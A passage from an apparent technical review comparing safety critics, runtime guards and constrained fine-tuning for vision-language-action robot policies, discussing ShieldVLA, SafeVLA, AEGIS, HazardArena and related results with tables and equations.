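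The score seems to fall when the image stops looking like a car driving along a racetrack, which can happen when the car turns off course before a crash. The drop didn't come from recognising an obstacle, since it was about 1.4 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and only 0.3 when it was close. Negating the safe captions hardly changed the drop in their score, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. A score based only on what all eight captions had in common, a racing car on a track, kept 73% of the effect. The drop also depended on the camera. On the racetrack, only the driver's view showed a clear drop, while in another environment only the overhead views did.

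This leaves the improvement on the hard driving task to explain. Tetteh and Fleming trained new policies there, replacing the changing confidence score with a constant in one group and with a recording from a different episode in another:

| Confidence score | Catastrophes |
|---|---|
| No CLIP | 28.1% |
| Computed from the current image | 19.2% |
| Constant | 17.6% |
| Recorded from another episode | 21.0% |

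The constant worked about as well as the real score, so the improvement is not evidence that CLIP recognised hazards. But the control replaced only the confidence weight. In the first study, the extra reward also included the similarity to the safe captions. If that was still present here, the images may have had some influence.

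## Which works better for large pretrained policies, a separate critic or costs in the objective?

Choosing between a separate critic and a cost in the training objective calls for an experiment on a large pretrained policy that changes only that choice. Tetteh and Fleming ran this kind of experiment on CLIP's confidence score, replacing it with a constant and changing nothing else to find out what it contributed. Several studies come close to doing the same for critics, but each also changes something besides the use of the critic.

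### What a fair test needs

A fair test would train a single critic using one VLA, one definition of a violation and one set of recorded runs. Researchers would use that critic as a penalty for one copy of the policy and as a gate for another. On a third copy, with fixed weights, the critic would reject actions or hand control to a recovery policy. Each version would get the same simulator time, computing power and tuning effort. Recovery RL came close to this by comparing methods that shared a type of critic, but its networks were very small.

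Fine-tuning a policy with costs in its objective also gives it more practice at its task, which complicates the comparison. If it then does the task better than a frozen policy with a safety filter, the extra practice may be the reason. Researchers should therefore also test the filter on a policy fine-tuned for reward alone.

The test should also report safe success, because a robot that never opens the fridge breaks nothing.

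### How ShieldVLA's gate works

ShieldVLA, which Tayal and Nambi published in September 2026, trains a safety critic alongside the policy and uses it to decide what the policy learns from each step. The critic $Q^s(o,a)$ learns from the discounted reachability equation, so a positive value means that the robot should be able to stay safe. The gate $\zeta$ depends on the critic's value for the policy's average action $\bar{a}$ under observation $o$:

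$$\zeta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q^s(o,\bar{a}) > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small buffer against errors. Training then minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\zeta\, L_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta)\, L_{\text{safety}}\right], \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = -Q^s(o,\bar{a})$$

When the gate is 1, the policy trains only on the ordinary PPO loss for task reward, as if there were no constraint. When the gate is 0, the loss no longer includes the reward. Instead, the algorithm finds the change to the action that would raise the critic's value and adjusts the policy's weights to move the action that way.

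At the fridge, as long as the gripper is clear of the jar, the policy learns only to reach the milk. If its usual action would wedge the forearm, it learns only to leave more room. After training, the robot runs this policy with no critic or other runtime guard.

The weight $\beta$ still behaves much like a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, dual ascent raises it if the average cost per episode $\bar{c}$ is over a budget $c_{\max}$ and lowers it otherwise:

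$$\beta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\beta + \eta\,(\bar{c} - c_{\max}),\ 0.5,\ 15\big)$$

In one test, the budget was 2.32 and the step size $\eta$ was 0.035, so an average cost of 12.32 would raise $\beta$ by 0.35. ShieldVLA has no separate recovery policy, because one network learns both the task and recovery. It combines a separate critic during training with a weighted safety term in the objective, so we can't judge from its results how well a critic works at run time.

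In environments with continuous actions, the critic's training target uses the current policy's next action, not the safest action. The critic therefore estimates how close the current policy will come to a violation. If that policy is unsafe, the gate may shut off the reward in states that a better policy could handle safely.

### Safety labels from a vision-language model

The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image. Tayal and Nambi get it from a frozen vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which answers a fixed set of questions about each image. For a wheeled robot, the questions cover the distance to the nearest obstacle, whether the robot is heading for it, signs of contact, hidden obstacles and room to manoeuvre. Each answer is a number from 0 to 1, and their weighted sum is a severity score $\rho$.

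They then fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $-(a\rho + b)$ tends to be positive in safe episodes and negative in unsafe ones. This requires only one label per episode, indicating whether anything unsafe happened.

The resulting labels are weak. On images from Safety-CHORES navigation, the scores distinguished frames in safe episodes from frames in unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. On difficult near-contact images from the wheeled robot, the best version reached 0.61.

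### Results in five simulated environments

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA on a car seen from above (Dubins-VL), a small wheeled robot driving to a coloured ball (TurtleBot-Nav), two Safety-CHORES household tasks and an arm reaching around a cylinder (Franka-Reach). All methods started from the same policy in each environment and got the same number of simulator steps and policy updates. Success means that the robot reached its goal without a single violation, so these rates are lower than ordinary task success. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average safety cost over 200 episodes:

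| Environment | No safety method | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.18 / 1.31 | 0.32 / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.38 / 12.1 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.24 / 1.22 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.18 / 6.34 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
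| Franka-Reach | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.29 / 6.8 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had the highest success rate in every environment and the lowest cost in all but Safety-CHORES navigation, where VisionCBF's was lower. ShieldVLA's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 over three training runs. SafeVLA has only one reported result per environment.

The headline result is a 57% average reduction in cost compared with SafeVLA, but the reductions in the table are 51%, 53%, 21%, 39% and 74%, which average about 47%. Comparing total costs instead gives a 55% reduction. The headline average gain of 0.13 in success matches the table.

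VisionCBF is the closest method here to a runtime guard. Tayal and Nambi classify it as a method that adds a filter to a fixed policy, but they don't explain how they adapted it to each environment. It had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five environments but a lower success rate in four. On Safety-CHORES navigation, its success rate was lower than that of the policy with no safety method.

ShieldVLA's results also depend on the buffer $\delta$. On Dubins-VL, a buffer of zero gave a success rate of 0.42 and a cost of 4.24, higher than SafeVLA's cost. A buffer of 0.05 gave a success rate of 0.46 and a cost of 0.82, both better than ShieldVLA's main result in the table. The default buffer of 0.2 gave a success rate of 0.37 in this test but 0.32 in the main one, so small differences on this task deserve little weight.

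### The same critic as a gate or a penalty

The five-environment comparison changes both the critic's training signal and its use. The most direct test changes only the use. Tayal and Nambi kept ShieldVLA's critic and its labels on TurtleBot-Nav but replaced the gated loss with

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ -Q^s(o,\bar{a})\big)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ followed the same update rule as $\beta$. Adding SafeVLA's result for the same environment helps separate the effects:

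| Training on TurtleBot-Nav | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic as a penalty | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| ShieldVLA's critic as a gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

Switching from SafeVLA to a penalty based on the new critic nearly halved the cost but did not improve the success rate. Switching from the penalty to the gate raised the success rate by 0.21 but lowered the cost by only 0.9. The cost on this task is the number of steps, each a tenth of a second, that the robot spends inside the obstacle's area, so the gate reduced that time by about a tenth of a second per episode. This reduction is about twice the standard deviation between ShieldVLA's training runs. The gain in success is too large to be chance variation among the 200 test episodes, but it comes from one simulated environment.

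The test also gives little evidence on whether penalties make a policy overly cautious where there is no danger. This penalty is zero wherever the critic's value is positive, so in clearly safe states both versions learn from the reward alone. They differ mainly in unsafe states, where the reward still pushes the penalty version towards the goal. The result suggests that dropping the reward in those states helps. SafeVLA's penalty applies everywhere, and testing the effect of that difference would require giving SafeVLA the same critic.

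### A simpler cost signal

Another ablation kept the gate and replaced the vision-language model's scores with a simple collision signal from the simulator, +1 when safe and −5 in a collision. Each cell again gives success, then cost:

| Environment | Gate, collision signal | Gate, vision-language scores | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.31 / 2.80 | 0.54 / 6.90 | 0.34 / 14.6 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.65 / 1.60 | 0.68 / 1.44 | 0.59 / 1.82 |
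| Safety-CHORES fetching | 0.60 / 7.14 | 0.49 / 5.50 | 0.34 / 8.98 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.25 / 1.20 | 0.45 / 3.50 | 0.34 / 13.4 |

The simple signal led to lower cost than the full method in TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, and a higher success rate in the fetching task. Tayal and Nambi write that the simple signal "collapses task performance" in three of the four environments, but their table shows a large drop in only two. They suggest that a signal that stays constant away from collisions makes the gate shut off the reward too early. The low costs and success rates in those two environments fit this explanation.

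This ablation also comes closer to a fair comparison with SafeVLA, which learns from violations that the simulator records. With a similar signal, the gate still had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all four environments. It succeeded more often on the two household tasks and slightly less often on the other two.

It is unclear how much ShieldVLA depends on good labels. Tayal and Nambi also tried a smaller vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, which scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on the near-contact images. The resulting policy did about as well on TurtleBot-Nav, with a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59. Training may average out much of the noise in the labels, or the benefit may come partly from something other than recognising hazards, as with the CLIP scores. Training the critic on shuffled scores would help distinguish these explanations.

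### New colours and lighting

Tayal and Nambi then changed the colours and lighting of the test scenes without further training. Success rates moved by at most 0.05 for either method, but the costs differed:

| Average cost | Normal | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav, SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| TurtleBot-Nav, ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
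| Safety-CHORES navigation, SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation, ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching, SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching, ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every case. On TurtleBot-Nav, either change raised SafeVLA's cost to about that of a policy with no safety method. But with both changes at once, both methods' costs on that task rose by about 55%.

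Tayal and Nambi attribute the advantage to the critic becoming more cautious in unfamiliar scenes, so that the gate steers the policy into recovery earlier. This can't explain the test results, because the critic and gate operate only during training. Any protection during the tests came from the policy's weights. The drop in navigation cost from 1.44 to 0.77 under harder conditions also has no tested explanation.

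### A runtime guard and fine-tuning on the same VLA

ShieldVLA's tests mostly compare ways of training. *SafeDojo* includes a direct comparison between a runtime guard and constrained fine-tuning. It put AEGIS, the geometric safety layer, on a version of OpenVLA-OFT and fine-tuned the same checkpoint with SafeVLA's method. The table gives the results on Levels I and II of SafeLIBERO:

| Method | Task success, I | No collision, I | Safe success, I | Task success, II | No collision, II | Safe success, II |
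|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT alone | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| With AEGIS | 32.4% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 88.5% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned with SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 75.9% | 49.5% |

The AEGIS guard prevented more collisions, but the robot finished so few tasks that it succeeded safely less often than the unguarded policy. In a Level I task with a mug and a pudding, AEGIS avoided every collision but the robot never finished, while the unguarded policy finished 38% of its runs. On physical arms, the unguarded policy completed 5 of 50 trials safely, compared with 8 for AEGIS and 18 for SafeVLA.

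Extra practice explains little of SafeVLA's lead in simulation, because fine-tuning the same checkpoint for reward alone barely changed its rate of safe success.

When Hu and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, added it to π0.5, task success rose. The starting policies may account for the difference. Without AEGIS, their π0.5 collided in 83% of episodes, and collisions often ruined the task by knocking objects over, so preventing them helped. The OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint had learned from collision-free demonstrations and collided in 36% of Level I episodes. AEGIS had fewer collisions to prevent there but could still push the arm into unfamiliar positions. How well each team tuned AEGIS for its policy could also matter.

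Because AEGIS relies on geometry, this comparison doesn't test a learned critic. The data also differed, since only SafeVLA learned from unsafe runs.

### When the danger is in the instruction

Some hazards depend on what the robot is asked to do. An arm makes nearly the same movement to put a phone on a tray as to put it on a hot stove, but only the second is dangerous. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks like this and tried two protections. One was a vision-language model that watched a frozen policy and could make it hold still. The other was fine-tuning on both normal demonstrations and runs in which the robot approaches the objects, then returns without completing the dangerous instruction.

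Across seven kinds of hazard, the outside model on average caught 77% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but no hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. Fine-tuning cut π0's completion rate on dangerous tasks from 33% to 4%, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%. On a physical arm, the completion rate fell from 39.6% to 0.4% for dangerous tasks and from 41% to zero for instructions to discard valuables.

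In simulation, the fine-tuned policy's remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that looked and sounded alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The outside model did well on that category, catching 93% of hazards to people, but it also flagged 22% of the safe tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two protections fail in complementary ways. Their figures don't show which is better overall, because they measured judgements for the outside model and actions for the fine-tuned policy. The fine-tuned policy also learned from examples generated from the benchmark's scenarios, while the outside model received no such examples. Neither protection used constrained reinforcement learning.

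### Detecting danger without knowing what to do

A learned critic could in principle avoid AEGIS's problem by choosing a safe action from among the policy's own proposals. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested the limits of this approach with VLAs in simulation. At each decision, the policy could propose 16 action chunks. The test used an exact copy of the simulator to predict each chunk's outcome and picked the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, the robot could lift its arm instead.

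With perfect predictions, the check raised the share of safe episodes for π0.5 on ten long LIBERO tasks from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. But when the first chunk looked unsafe, the check took 5 to 8 seconds, far too slow for a robot that needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

Bolla then trained six critics on 46,202 decisions. The best detected danger with an AUROC of 0.864, but a critic that saw only the state, and never the proposed action, also scored 0.864. The other five scored between 0.551 and 0.560 when they had to rank different actions from the same state. They had learned that reaching past a jar is dangerous, but they could barely tell which ways of reaching were safer.

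The training data may be the cause, since only 1,641 of the decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals. More such examples might help. Better ranking still wouldn't always lead to a safe choice, because in 43% of the dangerous situations on one group of tasks, none of 64 proposals was safe.

For π0.5, a simpler rule recovered most of the benefit. If the first proposal looked unsafe, the robot compared it with one or two short lifting motions and ignored the policy's other proposals. The share of safe episodes came within 0.8 percentage points of the full method's on one group of tasks and 3.5 on the other. The comparison still used the exact simulator, but the result suggests that giving the robot a different movement helps more than sampling more proposals from the policy.

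Weak ranking could also be a problem for ShieldVLA's gate. The critic only has to detect danger for the gate to shut off the reward, but the safety loss also depends on how the critic's value changes with the action. If the critic gets that change wrong, the safety loss will apply at the right moments but push the policy in poor directions.

### Training a policy to work with its guard

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) kept an AEGIS-style filter and changed the demonstrations to help the policy continue after an intervention. People demonstrated the task along curved paths and paths shifted left or right, instead of repeating one route, with no obstacles present. If the filter later pushes the arm sideways, the policy is more likely to have seen a similar position.

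They tested two VLAs on a physical Franka arm, with obstacles blocking the usual route. Safe success was as high as 90%, compared with 0% for the nominal policies. With both VLAs, varied demonstrations worked better than the same number of ordinary ones. They show mathematically that added demonstrations bring the training data closer to what the filtered robot will encounter, if those demonstrations are closer to it than the ordinary ones are. Nobody can check that condition in advance, because the filtered robot's path depends on the policy and the obstacles.

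*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a safety critic and a fallback policy for a four-legged robot against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. Together they form a safety filter. The task policy then learns a touchdown game with the filter switched on, and the filter stays on after training. In simulation, the robot won more often than with any of eight safe-learning methods that train a single policy for both the task and safety. The robot loses at once if it falls, causes a collision or steps off the field, so the win rate also reflects safety.

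Wu and colleagues used small policies, so their result may not carry over to VLAs. It does show that a guard need not limit a robot's performance if the policy has learned to work with it. Both approaches lose the convenience of leaving the policy unchanged, since it has to be trained to work with the guard.

### The best case for each side

The case for a separate critic is that it can protect a closed model and that its owner can replace it when the rules change. Park and colleagues also object that safety training often treats safety as one goal to weigh against others. In the tests of VisionCBF and AEGIS, the robot with the guard committed fewer violations than with SafeVLA but completed fewer tasks.

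Advocates of costs in the objective can cite *safe success*, on which SafeVLA beat AEGIS by 16.5 percentage points on Level I and 19 on Level II. On physical arms, SafeVLA completed more than twice as many trials safely. Li and colleagues describe the aim of safety training as stopping the policy from learning unsafe habits. ShieldVLA strengthens this case because its critic improved training and the robot didn't need the critic afterwards.

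The table compares the four ways of using a critic:

| | Penalty | Gate | Rejection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to policy weights | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Data | Many practice runs with recorded costs | Many practice runs with safety margins | Labelled violations, ideally with several actions tried from each state | Labelled violations and examples or practice of escaping |
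| Run-time cost | None | None | Critic, plus extra proposals from the policy | Critic, plus a second controller during recovery |
| Changing the constraint | Retrain the policy | Retrain the critic and policy | Retrain the critic, or give it a new image or instruction | Change the critic and perhaps the recovery policy |
| Typical failure | Low average cost hides rare violations, or the policy becomes timid | A false alarm removes the task reward | No proposal is safe, or the critic can't tell which one is | Control passes too late, or the task policy can't continue afterwards |
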